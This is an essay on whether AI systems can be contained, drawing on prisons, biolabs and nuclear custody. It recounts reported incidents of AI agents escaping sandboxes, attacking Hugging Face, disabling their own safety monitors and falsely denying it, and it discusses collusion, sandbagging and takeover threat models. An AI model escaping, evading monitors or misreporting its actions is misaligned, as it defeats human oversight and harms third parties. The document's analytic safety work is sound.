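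The agents also shared what they learned far more effectively than prisoners usually can. Once one agent found a way to the internet, others could use it almost immediately, so their runs were far from independent tests of the container.

Activity on the message board fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The agents had reached other companies' computers, but fortunately they still depended on models running at OpenAI. If the model weights had also got out, ending the runs would not have been enough to contain the agents.

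### Fixable errors or outgrown containment

The reassuring interpretation is that these were ordinary security mistakes. In the TechRadar article, a manager at the security company Forescout argues that this is an old problem, in which the instructions set one boundary and the technology enforces another. The Anthropic and Irregular cases fit this interpretation well, since closing the network would have prevented them.

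In OpenAI's own experiments, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software the company uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

Both results need some caution. OpenAI knew what had happened when it improved the monitor, so the monitor might do less well against unfamiliar behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and in June nobody did. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. At the same scale, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven attackers instead of 700. They would do far less damage, but a single agent was enough to start the message board.

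The more worrying interpretation is that models are improving faster than the barriers around them. The best evidence is that OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, whereas SandboxEscapeBench had tested models only on known types of weakness. OpenAI's agents regained internet access within about a day of the July repairs, and another agent got past the company's restrictions in September, after two months of further work on security. AISI's experience also supports this interpretation, because a test design that had seemed safe with earlier models stopped being safe without anyone changing it.

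If the causes are ordinary errors, incidents per run should fall as developers fix them, even as models improve. If capability is instead improving faster than containment, each fix should last less time than the one before. Nobody has published figures that would settle this, and reported incidents could rise simply because companies have started looking for them. For now, the cases with open networks favour the first interpretation and the attack on Hugging Face favours the second, at least for sandboxes that share a complicated service.

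None of the systems was superhuman in every domain. OpenAI's agents misjudged how the scorer worked, interfered with one another and overloaded the service they depended on. At AISI, the agent's attempt to hide where its traffic came from set off the alarm. These mistakes helped people notice the breaches, and a superhuman system might not make them, so the events of 2026 do not establish how well containment would work against one.

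## Arguments that a prisoner cleverer than its guards cannot be held

Nobody has tried to contain a superhuman system, so arguments that containment would fail rest largely on thought experiments. In most of these, the guard is far slower or less intelligent than the prisoner.

### Slow masters, child guards and ants

The engineer Eric Drexler expected superhuman machines but argued that people could confine them and use their results safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, disagreed. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that, over some years of their own time, the captives could almost certainly devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. A year for a captive would be about 32 seconds for the masters, so the captive could spend years planning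 a message while the masters read one page.

Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman" and thought a stronger kind would differ more profoundly. He suggested that running a dog's mind at very high speed might never produce a human insight.

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) imagines that a disease has killed everyone over the age of five except one adult. A group of kindergartners locks the adult in a cell and asks for help making humanity flourish. The adult wants that too, but the children veto anything that looks like an escape risk. They won't let the adult out to show them how to plant food, and they won't bring power tools into the cell because they don't understand the tools. Tegmark expects the adult to try to break out because the children's caution slows down work that everyone wants done.

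The adult might force a way out of a cell that children built, talk a guard into opening the door, or trick the children into handing over something useful for an escape. The guards would not have anticipated any of these plans.

In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares a person controlling an AI to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed, so the staff do almost a year's work in what the executive experiences as a week. Aguirre argues that limited communication, the difference in speed and diverging goals would together make control tenuous at best. He also thinks control would mean little even if the AI shared human goals, because people could not follow what it was doing.

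Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve their interests. The paper is about instructing a superhuman system, not confining it, but two of its scenarios resemble containment. In one, the humans may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants. In the other, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. The restrictions work in both scenarios, but they also prevent the humans from saving the ants.

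In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), Carlsmith quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conclusion about a contained superintelligence: "sooner or later, it will out." Carlsmith explains that researchers have traditionally doubted AI boxing because they expect a superintelligence to have strategies too varied and sophisticated for people to block.

### The argument in steps

The thought experiments about captives share an argument:

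1. Keepers hold a captive by foreseeing its escape plans and blocking them in advance, or by recognising a plan under way and stopping it.
2. A superhuman system would have a workable plan that its keepers could neither foresee nor recognise in time.
3. It would carry out that plan.
4. Keepers therefore cannot hold a superhuman system.

The second premise combines two claims that Carlsmith, also a philosopher, separates. The first is that humans could not have devised some of the AI's strategies. The second is that humans could not recognise some of them as dangerous while the AI was carrying them out. The table shows which defences remain in each case.

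| | Keepers could recognise the plan in time | Keepers could not recognise it in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Keepers could have thought of it** | Block it in advance or catch it under way | Block it in advance |
| **Keepers could not have thought of it** | Catch it under way | None, unless an existing barrier happens to stop it |

A prison's designers have to think of every escape plan in advance so that they can build barriers against it. Guards have an easier task, because they only have to recognise a plan under way. But some plans are hard to recognise even in full view. A chess program can make a move that looks harmless to its human opponent, who understands it only when the game is lost.

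Humans devised every escape plan in the prison record, so other humans could have thought of them too. The theft at Podolsk was also easy to imagine, although it was hard to detect. The record of human custody therefore contains many cases from the top row of the table but none from the bottom row, where keepers could not have thought of the plan, so it cannot confirm or refute the second premise.

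### Barriers that work without foresight

The first premise is false as stated, because a barrier can stop plans that its builders never imagined. A concrete wall stops every plan that depends on walking through it, including plans that no human could devise. Fallen rock can trap a miner even though it has no intelligence. A clever adult in a sealed, unattended cell with no tools will stay there, because intelligence helps a prisoner find an exit only if there is one.

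Suppose that keepers have left *k* workable exits in a container, and that a captive has a chance *f* of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the chance that the captive finds at least one exit is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

| Exits left open | Captive finds 1% of exits | Captive finds 50% | Captive finds 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | About 10% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

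Greater intelligence raises *f*, but it makes no difference if the container has no exits (*k* = 0). In the bottom row, about nine in ten of the weakest captives would fail to escape a container with 10 exits, so keepers who had held only a few such captives could easily believe that it had none.

Tegmark thought the AI in his story would very probably escape, because he and his readers could already identify several glaring flaws in its security. The story therefore describes a container with a large *k*, and is weaker evidence about one that specialists have spent years trying to break.

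The comparison with a slow chief executive also fits a wall poorly. Executives fall behind when proposals arrive faster than they can understand and decide on them, but a wall makes no decisions, so a faster prisoner does not overwhelm it. Keepers could also slow the prisoner down by running the AI on inferior hardware, one of Bostrom's control methods that *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) lists alongside boxing. This would remove at least some of the speed that Vinge's captive relies on, but it would also make the system less useful.

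### Rules for weaker guards

Five-year-olds make bad guards partly because they are less intelligent than adults, but also because they know little about locks and tools, tend to believe what adults tell them, and have no training. Procedures can make up for some of these weaknesses. If the children kept the key in another building and released it only when several of them agreed, an adult prisoner would gain nothing by charming the child at the door.

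Prison officers do not have to be cleverer than every prisoner. A locked door holds brilliant and dull prisoners alike, and a head count reveals when one is missing, provided that staff lock the door and do the count.

The children in Tegmark's story follow a sensible rule of keeping out any tool they do not understand, which they can apply without knowing what the adult is planning. The rule fails when they wrongly think they understand an object, much as the crews at Minot thought they knew what the missiles contained. Keepers cannot easily correct such mistakes, because a false belief feels the same as a true one to the person who holds it.

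The children's caution prevents farming lessons as well as escape attempts, and Conitzer's ants lose a cure in the same way. Vinge similarly thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman mind safe would also make it clearly less able, so competing developers would favour machines without such rules.

Role-plays in which confident adults opened the box suggest that human guards share the children's other weakness, gullibility. Guards could reduce it with training, a second guard and a strict limit on what they discuss, but these measures would mainly address kinds of persuasion that people already know about. A broad rule, such as never opening the container for any reason, would also cover arguments that nobody has thought of. It would work only if the guards kept to it after hearing an argument that seemed to justify an exception.

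### Why a useful AI is harder to seal in

An AI sealed off from all human contact is no use to a developer who wants answers from it, and each answer may influence whoever reads it.

The number of possible messages grows exponentially with their length. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 combinations, and a careful team could decide beforehand how to respond to each one. Thirty answers can form more than a billion combinations, and a page of text has more possible forms than anyone could review. Limiting a system to a few yes-or-no answers would bring it close to the sealed cell, but developers also want AI systems to write software and design drugs, which require more than 10 such answers.

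A captive may also escape without being cleverer than its keepers, because they have no complete list of the ways out. Carlsmith describes two equally skilled robbers, one of whom has to protect a painting in a museum while the other tries to steal it. The defender could have thought of any one of the thief's plans, but cannot block them all, because there may be an enormous number of them and most look innocent until it is too late. If there were 1,000 ways to steal the painting and the defender blocked 99 per cent of them, 10 would remain, any one of which would be enough for the thief.

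In 2026 OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in a sandbox that the company had tested for exits, so *k* was above zero there.

Unlike a list, a mathematical proof could in principle cover every possible input at once. Aguirre allows that developers might theoretically keep control of a superintelligence by using formally verified systems, which have mathematically proven properties, and expanding their capabilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require almost completely reversing the industry's current priorities. It would also leave some escape routes open, because a proof about a program covers only the properties its writers specified and holds only if the hardware works as they described. Such a proof cannot establish that a member of staff will refuse to let the system out.

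### How large the gap might be

Prisoners and guards are all human, so prisons have never tested custody across a gap in intelligence like the one between adults and five-year-olds, let alone between people and ants. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, points to human dominance over other species and the British colonisation of Australia for evidence about larger gaps.

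Both cases concern what a stronger group can do when it is already free. They give a reason to fear an escape but little evidence of how likely one is. The settlers' advantage in Australia also came from technology and organisation rather than greater intelligence.

Human dominance over other animals also depends on more than individual intelligence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith noted that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. A contained system might likewise have few tools and no allies. The comparison is only partly reassuring because, as he pointed out, AI systems can also form groups and use technology. A system trained on a large share of human writing is also far from uneducated.

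Conitzer suspects that many researchers who discuss superhuman AI are not imagining a gap as wide as the one between ants and humans. He finds little reason to expect that AI will end up only somewhat beyond the most talented people, who could still follow its plans with effort and help. That would require that nothing important lie permanently beyond human understanding, and he cites quantum physics as a sign that people may already be near their limits. He thinks it more realistic that a system could be far better than people at some things, such as engineering, but still worse at others.

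If he is right, the second premise may become true for some kinds of escape plan before others. Keepers might still recognise an attempt to manipulate them but miss an obscure hardware flaw. They could not use a test of general intelligence to determine when they had reached that point.

### Whether it would try, and how long keepers have

The third premise, that the system would carry out its plan, is plausible but not certain. Tegmark's adult has a reason to leave even though he shares the children's goal. But another captive might reject a plan that was unlikely to succeed, or prefer what its keepers offered it for staying.

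Carlsmith thinks that making escape harder can help even if some routes remain, because it makes trying less attractive. He also suggests rewarding cooperation, for example with limited computing power for the AI to use as it likes. Such rewards should work best on weaker systems, because an AI that could easily overpower its keepers could take the computing power without cooperating.

Bostrom's "sooner or later" adds the passage of time to the argument. If the chance of an escape stays at 1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance reaches 50 per cent after 69 years and then approaches certainty. But if keepers start at 1 per cent and halve the risk every year, the chance that an escape ever happens is below 2 per cent (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on). To keep halving the risk, developers would have to improve their containers much faster than they improve the systems inside, and at present they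 have strong commercial reasons to improve the systems.

### Containment before superintelligence

Carlsmith thinks restricting what AI systems can do is most promising before they become superintelligent. The most useful systems to contain would be too weak to overpower humanity under existing precautions, but able to help people greatly improve those precautions. If humans could detect every dangerous strategy such a system might pursue, the second premise would be false for that system.

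Keepers would still need to check enough of the system's actions, and quickly enough to stop an escape. Suppose they check one action in 1,000 at random. A system that can escape in five actions would have a 99.5 per cent chance of doing so unchecked (0.999^5). If it needed 1,000 actions, the keepers would have about a 63 per cent chance of checking at least one (1 − 0.999^1,000). But the system might take all 1,000 within minutes, before anyone responded to what the check found. Carlsmith regards these as serious practical problems, but expects that enough computing power and fast, trustworthy AI reviewers would do much to solve them.

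He is much less hopeful about containing a full superintelligence. He expects its keepers to need superhuman help to recognise its plans and block them in advance, and they would have to be able to trust that help. Another copy of the contained system is an obvious candidate for the guard, but it might side with the prisoner.

To prevent collusion, keepers could plant fake escape attempts to see whether the AI guard reports them, limit communication between the two systems, or reword messages to disrupt hidden signals. But a superhuman system might still cooperate with its guard in ways that humans could neither foresee nor detect, so keepers would face the original problem again. Carlsmith calls relying on such untrusted help "extremely dicey".

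Carlsmith argues that a developer with a trustworthy superhuman guard might still need the untrustworthy prisoner, because the guard need not be competitive. It could be slow and expensive, and keepers might consult it only occasionally while a cheaper system did most of the work. The guard also need not be a single superintelligence, since a group of weaker or more specialised systems might together provide superhuman advice.

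His plan depends on developers using weaker, contained systems to learn how to give AI systems motives that people can trust. They would need considerable success at this well before building a superintelligence. They would also have to recognise when a system was becoming too capable for human guards to contain. That may be difficult, because its abilities are likely to be uneven and it might deliberately do badly in tests.

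## Which conditions of human custody hold for an AI

Custody works partly because of conditions other than walls and guards. For example, an escape from prison usually does limited harm because the police can find the fugitive, and someone who steals a kilogram of uranium does not yet have a bomb. The table lists eight conditions that have helped prisons, laboratories and nuclear sites, with a judgement on whether each holds for present AI systems and for a superhuman one.

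| Condition | Prisons | Laboratories | Nuclear sites | Present AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captive is in one place | Yes | Yes, until it infects someone | Yes, except in transport | No | Only if the developer keeps one copy |
| Keeper can reverse an escape | Usually | Sometimes, by quarantine | Until someone uses the material | So far, while the weights stay in | Probably not |
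| Danger is known beforehand | Roughly | Usually | Yes | Partly, from earlier models | No |
| Number is small | At the highest security | At the highest level | Few sites | No | Only if the developer limits it |
| Events move at human speed | Yes | Yes | For theft | No | No |
| Punishment deters | Often | Staff only | Staff and thieves only | Little sign of it | Doubtful |
| Outsiders help with recapture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Perhaps, but they may be too slow |
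| Keeper can do without the output | Yes | In research, but not in vaccine making | In storage, but not in reprocessing | No | No |

### Location and number

A developer that serves customers keeps copies of its model wherever it has suitable computers. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, cites a Bloomberg report on why an AI "kill switch" may not be enough. Large models run across data centres around the world, which engineers design so that no single failure, such as a power cut, stops the service. This design also makes the service hard to shut down on purpose, and the developer may not control all of the data centres.

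The older fields keep numbers low where the danger is greatest. Only eight registered American organisations had approval for biosafety level 4 work in 2024, while Anthropic had 30,000 agents running at once on one platform. A developer with spare computers can start thousands of agents in an afternoon, whereas a prison service that wanted 30,000 more places would spend years building cells and hiring officers, and would have that time to think about security.

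The developer of a superhuman system could instead keep one copy of the weights at one site and run one instance at a time. This would restore two of the conditions in the table, but the developer would give up most of the income it could earn from running many copies.

### Escapes that nobody can reverse

Most escaped prisoners are soon back in custody, so a prison service can tolerate some escapes and learn from them. The service in England and Wales had hundreds of escapes to study while it reduced their number. A keeper who cannot tolerate a single escape has to make the container secure without that experience.

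Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the costly cases, he proposes cutting off what the AI needs to operate, including data centres, networks and electricity. People would then have to remove the AI before restoring any of these. It might have left dormant copies on many devices, and a single remaining copy could restart the incident.

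Finding nearly all the copies would therefore not be enough, although a police force that recaptured 99 per cent of fugitives would be doing very well. If investigators have a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they have about a 90 per cent chance of finding all of 10 copies (0.99^10), but less than a 1 per cent chance of finding all of 500 (0.99^500).

The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were still running at OpenAI, so OpenAI could end the attack by stopping them. If a model's weights escaped, people could still look for the computers running it, and a large model needs a lot of computing power. A superhuman system might hide its computing use, spread it across many owners or make itself smaller. Cutting the electricity could stop it, but Gruetzemacher warns that this could also disable equipment that keeps people alive.

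Biocontainment laboratories come closest to the problem of an AI that nobody could recapture, because doctors can end a small outbreak but may never get rid of a virus that has spread around the world. This is why researchers argued fiercely over very small annual risks from modified influenza. An escape rate that is tolerable for a prison would be far too high for a pandemic virus or for such an AI.

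### Choosing a container before the danger is clear

Laboratories already have some experience with dangers they have not identified. Hospital and diagnostic staff, for example, sometimes handle a specimen before anyone knows it needs stronger barriers.

*The AGI Containment Problem* describes how an AI could turn out to be more capable than its container was designed for. In its example, researchers train a system to get the highest possible score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code, and a capable system might find them too. It could then look for flaws in the computer that hosts the game, because controlling that computer might allow an even higher score. The researchers chose a container for a system that plays a game, and the system may escape before they learn that it can do more.

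Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy concluded that a test to find out whether testing is safe may itself be unsafe. Suppose one new model in 20 would escape from a light container during its first test. A developer that tests 14 models this way has about an even chance of at least one escape (1 − 0.95^14 is 51 per cent). The developer could start with a strict container and relax it as results come in, but a strict container limits what the test can measure, and a system that behaves well without tools may behave differently with them.

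Developers can currently estimate what a new model will do from what the last one did. This works as long as abilities improve gradually and somebody updates the precautions. AISI updated its precautions too late when it gave newer models open internet access. The approach also works better for familiar levels of danger than for new ones. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's policy gave specific ASL-2 requirements in six categories but described the measures for ASL-3, the level that applied to its latest models, more as outcomes and examples.

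### Speed

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot, and monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query. A staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. According to Stan, OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

A prison officer who responded within three minutes would have a good chance of catching a man climbing a fence. But the agents at Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions over five days, and at that average pace they would take nearly 370 more during a delay of two and a half hours.

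Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidental incidents, like the systems that halt trading in a falling market or shut down a nuclear reactor. Unlike a reactor, however, an AI might look for ways to disable its shutdown system. Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers less suitable against an AI that adapts to the response, and proposes planned, escalating measures for that case.

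Automatic shutdown does suit AI in one respect. A developer can usually save a run, stop it and resume it later, so a false alarm wastes some time and computing power. The developer can therefore set the alarm to go off at a much weaker sign of trouble than a prison governor would need before locking down a whole jail. The September failure is a reason to test the switch regularly, which California's governor told state officials to do in an executive order that month.

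### Punishment and help from outside

A threat of punishment works on someone who expects to be caught and has something to lose, and it is unclear what an AI system has to lose. *The AGI Containment Problem* suggests that a system with goals would want others like it to survive, because they would pursue the same goals. If so, deleting the copy that broke out would be a weak punishment as long as other copies remained. Deleting every copy would be a stronger threat, but the developer might not carry it out because it would be destroying its own product.

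Keepers could also deter an AI by making success less likely. Gruetzemacher argues that a well-prepared society would leave a hostile system less certain that a takeover attempt would work. That doubt could influence a cautious system even if it does not fear punishment. A system confident of winning, rightly or wrongly, would have less reason to hold back.

Members of the public can recognise a fugitive from a photograph, but an escaped AI running on a rented computer may look like any other customer's program. Outsiders are therefore more likely to notice its actions than to recognise it as an escaped AI. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI understood that its own agents were responsible. But *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) reports that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's most advanced models to analyse the attack, because both companies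 limit what their models will do in cybersecurity. It instead used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Developers impose those limits to avoid helping attackers, so removing them for everyone could cause more break-ins. Developers could instead arrange access in advance for organisations likely to be attacked, much as prisons and police forces agree beforehand on what to do after an escape.

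Governments have begun to consider how they would respond to a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI. A pulse or a shutdown would do enormous damage to everyone else, whereas police can search for an escaped prisoner without closing down the city.

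### When the keeper needs the output

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* compares boxing an AI to putting a person in solitary confinement. A prison loses little by isolating a dangerous prisoner, but a developer cannot isolate an AI completely and still use it, because each useful answer is also a way for the AI to influence the outside world.

The older fields had some of their worst trouble where keepers needed something from what they held. Richard Matt and David Sweat met Joyce Mitchell in Clinton's tailor shop, where prisoners worked. The *Brucella* release at Lanzhou came from a vaccine factory, and a vaccine maker at Pirbright had just grown thousands of litres of virus when foot-and-mouth disease got out. Material accounting is least reliable at reprocessing plants, whose purpose is to produce plutonium. This is partly because production involves larger quantities and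 more handling, but the need for output causes both.

Restricting how much an AI can say is one way to reduce the danger. The Oracle paper considers allowing only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each answer then carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. A probability given to three figures has about 1,000 possible values and carries about 10 bits. A 10-kilobyte computer program contains 80,000 bits, so a system that answered 100 three-way questions a day would need about 500 days to send one out. The restriction makes it hard for the system to smuggle out a harmful program, but it also makes it just as hard to deliver a program that a customer has ordered.

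A one-word answer can still do harm if the question is important enough, such as whether a drug is safe to give to millions of people. *The AGI Containment Problem* also suggests tightening the limits as a system becomes more capable. Beyond some level of intelligence, nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted system, and beyond a higher level, staff should be careful even with its logs. The systems that could be most useful would then face the tightest restrictions.

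The paper calls a containment mechanism "light" if it takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, and "heavy" if it severely reduces the AI's performance or usefulness. To see when a heavy mechanism is worth that loss, suppose a light container has a one in a million chance per answer of leading to a disaster, and a heavy one has a one in 100 million chance.

| Per answer | Light container | Heavy container |
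|---|---|---|
| Average value | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected harm if a disaster costs $10 billion | $10,000 | $100 |
| Net benefit | $10,000 | $4,900 |
| Expected harm if a disaster costs $100 billion | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Net benefit | −$80,000 | $4,000 |

The light container is better for the smaller disaster and much worse for the larger one. But if the developer would pay only a tenth of the larger disaster's $100 billion cost and the public would bear the rest, the developer's own figures would be the same as for the smaller disaster. It would make more money with the light container, while society as a whole would lose $80,000 on each answer. Regulation or liability could correct this if somebody could estimate the chance of a disaster, but nobody can do that for a superhuman system.

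Containing an AI also becomes harder if people depend on it in a way that no prison service depends on a prisoner. The Oracle paper warns that an AI could become so important to the economy that people would not dare switch it off, whatever it did.

### What a developer can do that a jailer cannot

A developer can stop an AI in the middle of a task, copy it and study the copy. *The AGI Containment Problem* recommends building containers that make full use of these abilities. All randomness should come from a recorded starting value, so that researchers can add measuring instruments, rerun the system on the same inputs and get the same result. They should also be able to return the hardware to its original state after each test. New York's inspector general had to question more than 170 witnesses about the escape from Clinton, whereas someone investigating an AI's escape might be able to replay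 it.

An exact replay requires control of everything the system saw. If an agent used the live internet, the websites may have changed since. A reset erases only what is inside the container. The agents at OpenAI and AISI left messages or instructions outside it, and later agents found them.

Clearing an agent's working memory also does not necessarily make it behave. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed in November that one of its agents, after such a reset, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects but is not sure that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

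The power to pause an AI depends on controlling the computers it runs on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference in November that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had also taken control of a large part of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's account is narrower and describes administrator access to part of its systems.

Developers can also check an AI's work far more thoroughly than a prison can check a prisoner's conduct. The Oracle paper proposes asking the system only questions that people could eventually solve themselves, then verifying a random sample of its answers. The sample is chosen only after the system has answered, so the system cannot save its honest answers for the test. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers are all correct, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of bad answers is 0.3 per cent. A million answers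 could still include 3,000 bad ones, so the method protects much better against frequent small lies than against one well-placed lie.

### Are AI systems easier to control than people?

Some researchers conclude from these advantages that AI systems will be easier to control than people. A developer chooses everything a system sees during training and can reward or correct each action. The developer can also try thousands of instructions on a system that remembers none of the earlier attempts. Researchers can alter a model's internal activity while it runs, which no prison could lawfully do to a prisoner's brain. When they find a method that works, they can apply it to every copy, and each generation of well-controlled systems can help them control the next.

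This argument is strong for current AI systems. OpenAI made its models far less inclined to attack infrastructure just by changing their instructions and software, which is easier than reforming a prisoner.

*Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply to an optimistic essay, argues that even if controlling AI had an easy technical solution, competition and failures to coordinate would keep AI takeover a concern. A developer in a hurry may not use the solution. The reply also argues that most of the optimistic case would no longer hold if developers trained future AI differently.

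Tests lose much of their value if the system can recognise them. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. If the system mistook every test for real use, the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent. If it recognised 99 per cent of them and behaved well for that reason, only 100 tests were informative, and the bound rises to 3 per cent. If it recognised all of them, the developer has learned nothing about how it behaves in real use. The developer usually cannot know which of these cases applies.

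The Oracle paper describes traps, such as leaving forbidden information within the system's reach, as important early in development but almost useless against a superintelligence, which would recognize an obvious trap. Random checks of ordinary work should remain useful for longer because they do not require an artificial situation, but they stop working once people can no longer verify the answers.

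Looking inside the system also has limits, because a developer can read every number in a model without knowing what most of them do. A prison officer cannot see a prisoner's thoughts either, but he can judge them from being human himself and having met many other prisoners. Much of what developers now know about an agent's intentions comes from its written reasoning. They would lose that source if future systems reasoned in a form that people could not read, or wrote down reasons other than the ones they acted on. Carlsmith adds that an AI asked to look for weaknesses in a container might deliberately leave some in place to use later.

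Current AI systems have already interfered with their own monitoring. On 3 October an OpenAI agent that had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports both cases and also mentions several agents that launched software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI has not established whether the agents were evading monitoring or following instructions too eagerly. Either way, the agents had access to the monitors, which is a mistake that a developer can correct.

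### Which lessons transfer

The most useful lesson from prisons is to check authorised exits as carefully as the walls. This applies to any AI, however capable, because a wrongly set permission is the operator's mistake. Recapture with outside help is a reasonable second line of defence against present systems, as long as they still depend on computers that somebody can find and switch off. Prisons' tolerance of a few escapes does not transfer to a superhuman system, because it depends on recapture, which could not be relied on for such a system.

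Biocontainment laboratories handle unidentified specimens under strict precautions until someone knows what they are. Developers should treat every new model the same way and add up the risk across all their sites. Quarantine could work against present systems if data centre operators had agreed on procedures beforehand. A fixed scale of safety levels, with a list of equipment for each, is unlikely to work for a superhuman system, because biologists based theirs on long experience of the diseases and developers have no similar experience of such systems.

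Two of the main protections for **nuclear material** fail for AI of any kind. Material accounting cannot detect copying, because a copy leaves nothing missing. Scarcity also offers little protection. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread easily once someone has released the weights. The two-person rule works for present systems when at least one of the two is a human who understands the work, but no human could reliably judge what a superhuman AI was doing.

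Physical barriers and close monitoring of whatever leaves the site are the parts of nuclear custody that transfer best to an AI. The Oracle paper observes that an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but could not kick down a wall without limbs. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, similarly argue that a superintelligence would still be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Gruetzemacher describes their approach as closing the reliable escape routes, so that the system has to use ones that carry a real risk of failure or detection, such as persuading a human. The staff who read the system's answers would then need at least as much protection as the hardware.
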